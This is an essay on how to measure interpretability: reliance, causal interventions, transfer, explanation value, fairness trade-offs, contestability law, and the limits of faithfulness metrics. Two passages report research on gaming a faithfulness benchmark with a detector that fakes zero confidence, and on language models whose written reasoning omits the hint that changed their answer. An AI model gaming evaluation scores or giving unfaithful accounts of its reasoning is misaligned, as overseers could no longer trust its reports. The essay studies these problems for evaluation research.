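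Suppose an AI gives two loan officers the same 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, of which 80 are right.

| | Officer 1 | Officer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 12.5% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 20% |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 86 |

Officer 1 accepts more advice and would probably report more trust, but Officer 2 makes fewer mistakes. This is why Shen recommends calibrating trust to a model's performance, not just increasing it. The lender can't tell from the two rates alone, however, which officer to prefer. If rejecting right advice costs three times as much as accepting wrong advice, Officer 1's mistakes cost 26 units (4 × 3 + 14) and Officer 2's cost 34 (10 × 3 + 4). A single score for reliance therefore depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

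People may also accept advice because they had already reached the same answer, in which case they didn't rely on it. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, then counting how often they switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. These rates isolate the effect of the advice better, but answering first may change how people treat it. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's weights no longer made people worse at correcting it if they had first made their own estimates.

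The rate at which people rely on a system does not measure how comfortable they are with it. A doctor may dislike and distrust a system but follow its advice because the hospital requires it. Researchers who want to know about both behaviour and feelings need to measure each separately.

### Causality

In the pneumonia model, changing the asthma input from "no" to "yes" while leaving the other inputs alone lowers the predicted risk of death. The input is therefore a cause of the prediction, although asthma did not cause patients to survive. Lipton's criterion concerns causes in the world, such as the aggressive treatment that patients with asthma received, while most of the scores researchers have developed since concern causes inside the model.

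Researchers can score a model as a source of causal hypotheses by counting how many of its suggestions experiments confirm. If experiments confirm 6 of 20 causes suggested by a model and 3 of 20 proposed by specialists working without it, the model has been useful. This score is slow and expensive to obtain, and for some questions it is unobtainable because the experiment would be unethical, such as assigning people to smoke. Scientists can try to infer causes from existing records, but Lipton notes that the methods for doing so tend to require strong assumptions. Choosing a simpler model doesn't remove the difficulty, because linear models also fail to separate essential correlations from spurious ones, as Lipton points out in his symposium paper.

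Causes inside a model are easier to test because researchers can change any part of it and run it again. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give three scores for a component, such as a group of neurons:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the component disabled ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the component active ÷ normal performance

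specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ total effect on the target and control behaviours

Suppose a language model solves 90% of addition problems. It solves 27% after researchers disable one group of neurons, and 72% when they disable everything except that group. The necessity score is 1 − 27/90 = 0.7, and the sufficiency score is 72/90 = 0.8. Disabling the group lowers accuracy on addition by 63 percentage points. If it also lowers accuracy on control tasks such as spelling by 7 points, the specificity score is 63/(63 + 7) = 0.9.

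"Disabling" a neuron means replacing its activation with a reference value, so the scores depend partly on that value, much as a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted part of a photograph. As with the two credit reports, if two groups of neurons can each do the addition, disabling either one changes little, so both appear unnecessary. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each result with the effect of disabling random components of the same size.

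An interchange intervention tests the more detailed claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Consider 27 + 64. A person adding by hand gets 11 from the ones digits, carries a one and reaches 91. In 18 + 11 there is nothing to carry. If a network adds in the same way, some of its activations should record whether to carry. Researchers run the network on 18 + 11, copy those activations into its run on 27 + 64 and let the calculation continue. The output should change from 91 to 81. The score is called interchange intervention accuracy:

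accuracy = swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts ÷ all swaps

The carry may be recorded across a whole layer, so researchers train an alignment map to find it. This is a reversible function that turns the layer's activations into a new list of numbers, one or more of which should hold the carry. They swap only those numbers, then convert the list back into activations.

A high score means little if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can make any algorithm for a task fit any network that performs it. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the inputs from their activations and arrange the swap so that the network produces whatever output the algorithm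 requires.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, and has to complete the sentence "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm works out the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With a complicated map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for language models with random parameters, which had not learned the task, so the score reflected what the map had learned.

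Testing on new data can expose this. One map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. But in other experiments, complicated maps did well on new data of the same kind, so a held-out test is informative only if its data differ from the training data in a relevant way.

Another safeguard is to allow only linear maps, often rotations, which turn the axes used to read the activations but can't bend them. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps fitted the algorithm nearly perfectly only once the language model was fully trained, so the maps' scores followed the model's progress more closely. The restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports evidence of non-linear storage in some smaller networks, but no known case of a pretrained large language model storing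 a causal variable this way. Researchers have some reason to prefer linear maps, though a negative result could mean that the map was too simple.

Linear maps can also score well for the wrong reason, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*. They invented a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They took Pythia-1B, a small language model, and trained a map on it that was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. When they used the map to swap gender between sentences, the model's preference between singular and plural verbs changed as the rule predicted.

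One pattern of activations in the model differed between masculine and feminine subjects, and another influenced whether the verb was singular or plural. A subject's gender is irrelevant to that choice, but the map combined the two patterns into a single value. Swapping that value made a difference in gender affect the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

Nobody would believe that a language model follows this rule, so the mistake is easy to recognize. The carry in addition is more troublesome because it is plausible, and a benchmark for interpretability methods includes it as a feature that a model might use. The same type of map appeared to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which solves 99.1% of two-digit additions. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions of activation that the map had used, the model still solved 98.8%. In Barez and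 colleagues' terms, the necessity score is

1 − 98.8/99.1 ≈ 0.003

The feature passed the interchange test although the model barely needed it. Networks can compensate for a missing part, so a low necessity score is strong evidence, but not proof, that the feature was unimportant. Reporting the necessity score alongside the interchange result gives readers a better chance of spotting a parasite feature.

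### Transferability

Even a perfect account of how the pneumonia model uses the asthma input would not reveal how the model would perform in a hospital that treated asthma patients differently. Caruana and colleagues describe the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on the same patient records, and neural networks predicted best. But a model made of readable rules included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers suspected that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see, so they judged the networks too risky to use on patients.

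Tests on the hospital's records could have missed a large error. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with aggressive treatment and 15% would die with ordinary treatment. A model that predicts 5% matches the records, but its prediction is 10 percentage points too low for patients who get ordinary treatment.

The usual way to measure transferability is to test the model on data from different conditions:

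transfer gap = performance on familiar conditions − performance on changed conditions

*WILDS* (2021), by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, is a collection of ten datasets for such tests. One of them is used to test how well a model detects tumours in images of tissue. With standard training, accuracy was about 93% on new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but about 70% on images from another hospital. A random split of the original images would not have revealed this 23-point gap.

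The number applies only to the change the researchers tested. A tumour model that works in every available hospital may still fail when a hospital buys new equipment. For the pneumonia model, a useful test would need records of asthma patients who had received ordinary treatment. The hospital might have few such records, and somebody would have to suspect a problem before looking for them. The readable rule gave researchers a reason to suspect one.

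Some changes happen because people respond to the model. Lipton gives the example of American credit scores, which people can raise without becoming more able to repay. Someone who owes $2,000 on a $5,000 credit limit is using 40% of it. If the lender raises the limit to $10,000, the figure falls to 20% although the debt is the same. A researcher can simulate this trick and measure how much worse the score then predicts repayment. Borrowers may find other tricks once the model is in use, so the test has to be repeated.

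Deliberate attacks are even harder to anticipate. Lipton mentions image classifiers that make mistakes after changes too small for people to notice. Researchers measure resistance to these attacks by setting a limit on the change, such as how much any pixel may vary, and searching for the most damaging change within that limit. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. It doesn't measure resistance to changes beyond the limit, which may include rotating the image or putting a sticker on the object.

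Researchers can also report a model's worst result over a family of changes. This is more cautious than reporting an average, but someone still has to choose the family. Researchers can therefore measure transferability for any change they can describe and obtain or simulate data for. A hospital or lender should ask which changes a test covered before relying on the result.

### Informativeness

Lipton explains informativeness with the example of a student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. The adviser could just name a conference, but that would not help the student combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. A model's explanation should likewise help someone make a better decision than the output alone would.

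Decision theory offers a direct measure of this help, the value of information:

value of an explanation = expected payoff of the best decisions with the prediction and the explanation − expected payoff of the best decisions with the prediction alone

Suppose a model flags a group of patients as likely to have cancer, and 60% of them do. An operation is worth 10 points to a patient with cancer and costs a healthy patient 10 points, compared with no operation. A surgeon who knows only that the model has flagged a patient should operate, because the expected payoff is

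0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points

Now suppose an explanation shows which part of the scan most affected the prediction. For half the patients it is a lump, and 90% of them have cancer. For the other half it is a label in the corner of the scan, and only 30% have cancer. Operating on a patient from the first half has an expected payoff of 8 points. For the second half the expected payoff would be −4, so the surgeon should not operate and gets 0. The average with the explanation is

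0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 points

The explanation is worth 4 − 2 = 2 points per patient. If the shares with cancer were 65% and 55% instead of 90% and 30%, the surgeon should operate on both halves, with payoffs of 3 and 1. The average would be 2 points, the same as without the explanation. The surgeon would know a little more about each patient, but the explanation would be worth nothing for this purpose because it would never change the decision.

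*Explanations are a Means to an End* develops measures of this type. It distinguishes between the most that anyone could gain from an explanation and what people actually gain when they see it. The two can differ because a surgeon, for example, may overlook or misunderstand the explanation. If the possible gain is high but the actual gain is low, researchers should improve the presentation or the training. Better presentation cannot help if the possible gain is low.

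An explanation's value also depends on what people already know. A surgeon who notices without help that the model has reacted to a label gains nothing from being told, but a trainee might.

Barez and colleagues suggest a simpler score, explanation utility, which is the gain in forward simulation accuracy from seeing an explanation. The score is easier to obtain because it counts every correct prediction equally, so researchers don't need to decide how serious each mistake is. But an explanation can improve predictions about hundreds of trivial cases and still not help with the few that matter. Barez and colleagues also propose measuring how much more often people fix a model's errors when they have an explanation, which is closer to measuring the practical benefit to a developer.

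Lipton himself helped design a quantitative test of explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2022), Danish Pruthi, Lipton and their colleagues compare "student" models that learn, with or without explanations, to predict the outputs of a "teacher", the model they want to explain. This is much like the automated comparison in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. They test the students on new examples without explanations, and the score is the difference in accuracy between students that learned with explanations and those that learned without them.

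They withhold explanations during the test because an explanation could reveal the teacher's output. For example, an explanation method could highlight the first word of a review whenever the teacher's output was "positive" and the last word whenever it was "negative". A student that saw the highlighting in the test could predict every output correctly without having learned how the teacher classifies reviews. Without the highlighting, the student can use only what it learned from the explanations earlier.

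Pruthi and colleagues used the test on text classification and question answering to compare methods that highlight important words. They found measurable differences between the methods, and the results were moderately to highly consistent across types of student. Lipton had asked for this kind of evidence in 2016.

The students were neural networks, however, so they might learn from patterns that people would not notice, or fail to use an explanation that people would find obvious. The result also depends on how many examples a student gets, since with enough of them it could learn to imitate the teacher without explanations. The test is a good way to check whether explanations contain usable information about a model, but measuring how useful that information is to surgeons or loan officers would require a study with them.

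### Fairness between groups

Surgeons and patients usually want the same outcome, so they may roughly agree on what a decision is worth. Agreement is harder to reach about predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend, Lipton's main example for fair and ethical decision-making. Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness for such predictions, and each is easy to calculate, but they can conflict with one another.

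In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, the risk tool that Jacobs and Wallach discuss. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The tool's developer used a different measure of fairness, also reasonable, and replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

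Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2016) why a tool can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of people who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of those flagged as high-risk who reoffend.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of those who reoffend whom the tool did not flag.
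- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the tool flagged.

Anyone who knows the first three can calculate the fourth:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Dividing the number of people it flags wrongly by the number who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate.

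Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of those who reoffend) | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged in total (60% of flags are correct) | 583 | 350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

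A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of people who reoffend in each. Yet people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The designers could lower group A's false-positive rate to 0.20 and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the formula then requires an FNR of 0.70, so the tool would miss 70% of those who reoffend in group A and 30% in group B.

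Better programming cannot remove this conflict while the base rates differ and the tool still flags some people wrongly. A more accurate tool can make the differences smaller, but otherwise somebody has to decide which mistakes matter most. A defendant might care most about the false-positive rate, because it concerns people who lose their freedom without good reason. A judge interpreting a flag might care more about the PPV.

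The base rates are also uncertain. COMPAS's developer counts new arrests, so if the police arrest people in group A more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 0.5 and 0.3 is due to policing. The formula would still hold for arrests, but equalizing any of its rates would not make the tool fair with respect to crimes committed.

These measures presuppose that a court should use predictions of risk. In a footnote, Lipton suggests that punishing people on the basis of risk is fundamentally unethical in most circumstances. Someone who accepts that view would object even to a tool with the same error rates for every group.

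Reading a model's explanations can't safely replace calculating its error rates. Lipton cites reports that hiring and college admissions decisions attributed to qualities such as "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A model that gives similar reasons could satisfy a reader who checks one decision at a time, while comparing error rates across groups would reveal the pattern. But group rates do little to help a person find out whether the decision about them was wrong.

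### Challenging an individual decision

Lipton argues that for people to contest automated decisions, explanations must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and there must be a way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they are false. An applicant told "You missed a payment in March" can check a bank statement, while one told "Your score was too low" has nothing to check. In 2016, Lipton found that little published work on interpretability addressed contestability.

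European law has since made the subject more pressing. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In his symposium paper, Lipton noted that lawyers still disputed whether this gave people a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of that dispute on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22.

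The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria and refused a customer a contract because of her credit standing. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that an explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it.

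According to the legal news service MLex (2025), the organization responsible must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that people can understand which of their personal data it used. The court also held that sending someone a complex formula is not enough. It may be enough to tell them how far different personal data would have changed the result, which resembles the counterfactual questions that researchers ask participants in experiments. If the organization believes that disclosing this information would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

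Researchers can therefore test explanations against the purpose given in the ruling, though it sets no minimum standard. A list of the five most important inputs might score well on faithfulness and still leave an applicant unable to tell whether the lender used a false figure.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The decision must have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. The organization using the system must provide the explanation, and the developer must give that organization the information it needs. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including creditworthiness assessments, but not safety components in critical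 infrastructure.

It is less clear when people can start using this right. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that its own date has not moved. However, Section 1 of Chapter III sets the rules for which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The GDPR right upheld in C-203/22 does not depend on these dates.

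Researchers could measure contestability by putting a known error in each of a set of files. Suppose 100 volunteers each receive a loan refusal based on a file with one false entry, along with an explanation. Of these, 60 find the error, 45 of them submit a challenge, and the lender corrects 30 of the decisions. Of 100 given no explanation, the lender corrects 10. The explanation raises the rate of successful challenges from 10% to 30%, and the counts at each step show where the other attempts failed. If most people find the error but few get the decision changed, the lender needs a better complaints procedure, and rewriting the explanation would achieve little.

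Real complaint records are a weaker source because they leave out everyone who never realized they had something to challenge. A lender whose explanations are useless may receive few complaints and look better than one whose explanations help people find mistakes.

The experiment would measure only challenges to facts. An applicant might agree that every entry in the file is correct but object that a lender should not judge people by their postcode. With no false entry to find, the researchers would have to decide for themselves whether the objection was good before counting it as a success.

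## Why some criteria resist a number

Researchers cannot determine by experiment whether an applicant is right to object that a lender should not judge people by postcode. This is one of six reasons to doubt that anyone can fully measure interpretability or the aims behind it. Some of these reasons rule out much less measurement than they first appear to.

### A complete score would make the explanation unnecessary

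Lipton writes that interpretations serve objectives people think important but "struggle to model formally". An argument against measurement follows from this:

1. People want an interpretation when they cannot fully write down what they want from a model.
2. A complete formula for the success of an interpretation would have to include everything they want from the model.
3. Anyone who had that formula could score the model with it directly and would not need the interpretation.

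Therefore, wherever people need an interpretation, nobody has a complete formula for its success.

The argument has exceptions. Doshi-Velez and Kim count trade-offs between two fully specified aims as cases that call for explanation. A complete formula can also produce its result too late. A lender can define a good loan as one the borrower repays, but it may wait ten years to find out whether the borrower does, and an explanation could help in the meantime.

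Even without the exceptions, the conclusion applies only to complete formulas. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest scoring an explanation by whether it helps people find more errors, learn new facts or discriminate less. Suppose researchers put ten faults into a lending model, and auditors find three without explanations and seven with them. The explanations helped the auditors find four more faults, and the researchers can measure that gain without a full list of what can go wrong with a lending model.

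This score tests only ten faults that somebody thought of, so explanations that expose them may still miss a fault nobody has imagined. Researchers can reduce the problem by copying faults that surprised people in earlier models, such as the link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia model.

People can also produce a number without a formula. A panel might read 200 loan decisions and mark the ones it considers discriminatory, even if no member could write down a rule for identifying them. The share of marked decisions is a score, and researchers can test its reliability by giving the same decisions to a second panel. The argument therefore rules out a complete formula, but not partial scores or scores based on judgement.

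### Nobody has agreed on the weights

A partial score might combine several properties into one total, as a school grade does. But the properties of a good explanation, such as the 12 that Nauta and colleagues list, can vary independently, so a total needs weights. People have not agreed on any weights, and different weights can produce different rankings. If all of this is true, no overall ranking of explanations is uniquely correct.

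Two explanations with two properties are enough to show the effect:

| | Compactness | Correctness | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Explanation B | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.69 |

A ranks higher when compactness and correctness have equal weight, but B ranks higher when the weight on compactness drops below about 0.45. A small disagreement about weights can therefore reverse the ranking.

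The effect of equal weights depends on how each criterion is scaled. Suppose the researcher calculated compactness as 1 − (number of rules / 20), and A has two rules while B has eight. Dividing by 50 instead gives A a compactness of 0.96 and B one of 0.84. With equal weights, B now has the higher overall score, 0.795 to 0.73, although neither explanation has changed.

Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting each property separately. Some comparisons then need no weights. For example, an explanation that scored 0.5 on compactness and 0.4 on correctness would rank below both A and B whatever the weights.

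When weights are needed, the purpose of the explanation can help set them. An auditor looking for discrimination has time to read and must not be misled, so she might require a correctness of at least 0.7 and then take the most compact explanation that qualifies. That rule selects B. The rule is still a judgement, but other people can see and dispute it. The lack of agreed weights is a good reason to distrust a general ranking of explanation methods, but not the separate scores.

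### Quality depends on the person, the task and the time

The auditor's rule would not suit a doctor at a bedside, who may have one minute to read. If the quality of an explanation is how well it helps someone do something, the same explanation can be good for one person and useless to another. A number computed from the explanation alone is the same for both, so it cannot measure quality.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe three people with different questions. A regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model. A physician wants to make sure a clinical model does not rely on features with no biological relevance. A developer wants a list of every feature the model uses, so she can remove the rest. No single explanation can answer all three questions.

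People can ask different questions about the same system. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples about the safety of self-driving cars range from general curiosity about how the cars make decisions to a fixed list of situations to check, such as the sensor readings that would make a car leave the road by 10 centimetres. Between these is the question of whether the car drives safely in cities, for which nobody has a full list of situations.

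How well an explanation works can depend on who uses it, for what task, and how much time they have. Researchers can account for this by reporting the group, task and time limit along with the result, as in Doshi-Velez and Kim's table of tasks and methods. Similarly, doctors prescribe many drugs as an amount per kilogram because the right dose depends on the patient's weight.

Some criteria are hard to measure mostly because they require so many experiments. Testing every combination of three levels of expertise, three time limits and ten tasks would take 90 experiments for each method of explanation. If a few factors predicted most of the results, researchers could run far fewer, but they would still learn only about the average member of a group. That is little help to an applicant who has a legal right to an explanation but does not understand the one that most people do.

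### Some criteria contain a value judgement

Doctors can measure whether a dose works because they largely agree on what counts as recovery. People have no such agreement about what counts as fair, and two ideas from philosophy help explain why.

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called concepts such as courage and brutality "thick" because people who use them describe an action and judge it at the same time. W. B. Gallie wrote in 1955 about "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy. People agree roughly what these concepts are about and that they matter, but they defend rival accounts and have no neutral test for choosing between them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives fairness and privacy as examples of contested concepts.

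The argument from value judgements runs as follows:

1. To call a decision fair is partly to approve of it.
2. A measure of fairness has to specify which facts earn that approval.
3. The measurement can establish those facts, but it cannot establish that they are the right ones to look at.

Therefore, no measurement can show by itself that a decision is fair.

Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in one district and 45% in another, and differences in income account for the whole gap. One person thinks this is fair because the lender judged each applicant on ability to repay. Another thinks it is unfair because employers and banks used to deny people in the poorer district jobs and credit, and the lender is prolonging the effects. They accept the same figures, so a larger sample would not settle the disagreement. The conflict between fairness measures for COMPAS is similar, except that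 each side has a formula for fairness.

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova discusses what she calls mixed claims, which are empirical claims about something that researchers cannot define without a value judgement. One example is the claim that long commutes reduce well-being. She argues that research on mixed claims can still be objective if researchers state the value judgement openly and discuss it with the people it affects.

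Measurement can also change people's minds about values. Someone who wants equal false-positive rates may reconsider on learning how many more reoffenders the tool would then miss. But she still has to decide how much that fact matters against the other things she cares about. The argument therefore shows only that measurement alone can't determine which definition to choose, and it doesn't apply to everything on Lipton's list. For example, whether a tumour model works in a second hospital is a factual question once someone has chosen the hospital and the measure of accuracy.

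### Faithfulness usually has no answer key

Faithfulness also seems to be a factual matter, since an explanation either reflects what the model did or does not. But to score an explanation, a researcher has to compare it with a true account of the model's reasoning. Anyone who already had that account would not need the explanation, so in most cases the comparison can't be made.

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg made this argument about language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They concluded that people's opinions of an explanation can only measure its plausibility. They also rejected people's success at a task as evidence of faithfulness, and described an imaginary system to show why. When the system's answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would learn to distrust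 answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting never showed what the system had relied on.

Researchers had been testing faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg traced the tests to three assumptions. The first is that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if it makes similar decisions about them. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse all three, but observed that researchers mostly used them to prove methods unfaithful by finding a counterexample.

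Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to keep finding counterexamples to claims of faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies a model and so loses information, and some input will reveal the loss. They thought a strictly faithful explanation was a "unicorn", so they asked for a measure of how faithful an explanation is. A method might be faithful enough to be useful for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not for others.

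Researchers have since developed many graded scores, but the scores often disagree. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) examined 10,276 cases in which a language model had switched to a wrong answer after a hint, and measured how often the reasoning it wrote before answering acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to the search raised the rate to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by the search and panel, but seventh by Claude's judgements.

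The methods disagreed most about hints that appealed to somebody's opinion. The search and panel counted 97.3% of these cases as faithful, and Claude counted 53.9%. Young thinks they differed because the search looked for any mention of the hint, while Claude judged whether the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer. He takes the results as evidence that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model. The results could also mean only that researchers were using "faithfulness" for two different questions, each of which may have a factual answer.

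Deletion and preservation tests can conflict. Suppose a lending model gives a 90% probability of refusal to an applicant with a low income and a missed payment reported by two credit agencies. The missed payment adds 60 percentage points if at least one report is present, and the low income adds 10.

| The explanation names | Probability of refusal after deleting it | Probability of refusal after keeping only it |
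|---|---|---|
| The first agency's report | 90% | 80% |
| Low income | 80% | 30% |

The deletion test favours the explanation that names income, and the preservation test favours the one that names the report.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between several published measures. They argue that faithfulness is underspecified because it requires an accurate claim about the model without fixing what the claim is. In this case, "the refusal depends on this report" is false, but "this report is nearly enough for a refusal" is true. Once someone decides which claim the explanation makes, a researcher can check it by running the model, which supplies part of the missing answer key. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and proposed that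 an explanation should also match what people will take it to mean.

It can be hard to decide what an explanation claims even when the law describes its purpose. American lenders must give the "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant's risk score with an approved applicant's score and dividing the difference among the factors that cause it. Shanklin and colleagues test this procedure on an invented applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to her risk, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

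The procedure splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 points to each factor involved, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone changes the risk would solve this case but fail in others, such as when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one fault would then change nothing, so the notice would list neither. The lender has to choose a rule according to what the notice is for.

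Another reply is to create cases where the faithful explanation is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this by changing the facts that language models worked from, in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. For example, one version of a model would treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another would treat London as the capital. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but "because Berlin is" would be a faithful explanation only for the first. A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and a metric that scored at random would do so half the time.

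Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks with two language models, and no metric beat 50% in all eight tests. The most reliable one beat it significantly in five. Graded versions of the metrics did much better than yes-or-no versions, which seems to support Jacovi and Goldberg. On one task, a metric that replaces the model's reasoning with dots rose from 0.8% to 82.4% when graded. However, ties count as failures, and yes-or-no metrics often tie because they give both explanations the same mark. With the other language model, the graded version scored only 28% on that task.

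These tests depend on the alterations working, and a check suggested that in one of the four tasks they often didn't. Known answers can still expose a bad metric. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), one proposed metric clearly distinguished two models that a separate criterion had already ranked, but it put them in the wrong order. Without that criterion, researchers might have taken the clear difference as evidence that the metric worked.

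The lack of a known correct explanation to check against is a serious obstacle to evaluating explanations of large models in ordinary use. It is less of a problem when researchers test a specific claim, or when they built the model and know what is in it. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that faithfulness comes in degrees has held up, but the field still has no agreed scale for measuring it.

### Optimizing a score can detach it from its aim

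A score that works well in a study may stop working once developers try to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control.

Any proxy score is useful while the things that raise it also serve the aim it stands for. But someone who wants the highest score has a reason to use anything that raises it. If it is easier to raise the score without serving the aim, the score will eventually stop reflecting the aim.

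Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, including Lipton, showed how easily this can happen in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023). They studied comprehensiveness, a deletion test for text that measures how much a model's confidence falls without the words an explanation highlights. If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

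A review with missing words looks different from an ordinary one, so Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to tell them apart and attached it to the original model. The model handled ordinary reviews as before, but when the detector found that the highlighted words were missing, the system reported a confidence of zero. In the example, this raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7.

The trick raised one explanation method's average score on a set of film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions for ordinary reviews and the explanations stayed the same. It also raised the score for randomly highlighted words from 0.01 to 0.65, which is higher than the 0.38 that the best real method scored without the trick.

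This exploit was deliberate, so it does not show that developers are cheating. But developers can mislead people without building an exploit. Haufe and colleagues cite the concern that a developer can make a new method look faithful by choosing a metric that suits it. Scores that developers did not choose or train on give some protection, particularly if they have not seen the test cases.

Hsia and colleagues still see some hope of finding better metrics. They compare the search to the years of proposals that came before differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person.

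Goodhart's law applies to human judgement as well as to formulas, because any criterion can fail once people optimize for it, including a reader's approval. In 2016 Lipton warned that explanations "optimized to placate subjective demands" could be misleading but plausible, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a lender tries 1,000 versions of its refusal letter and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints. That letter may be the most soothing, and the lender might never notice that it leaves out the real reason for refusal.

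### The case for formal definitions

Haufe and colleagues blame much of the trouble on a lack of formal definitions. In their view, researchers usually design an explanation method first and look for uses afterwards, without stating what a correct explanation would be, so the method itself ends up defining what it is supposed to find.

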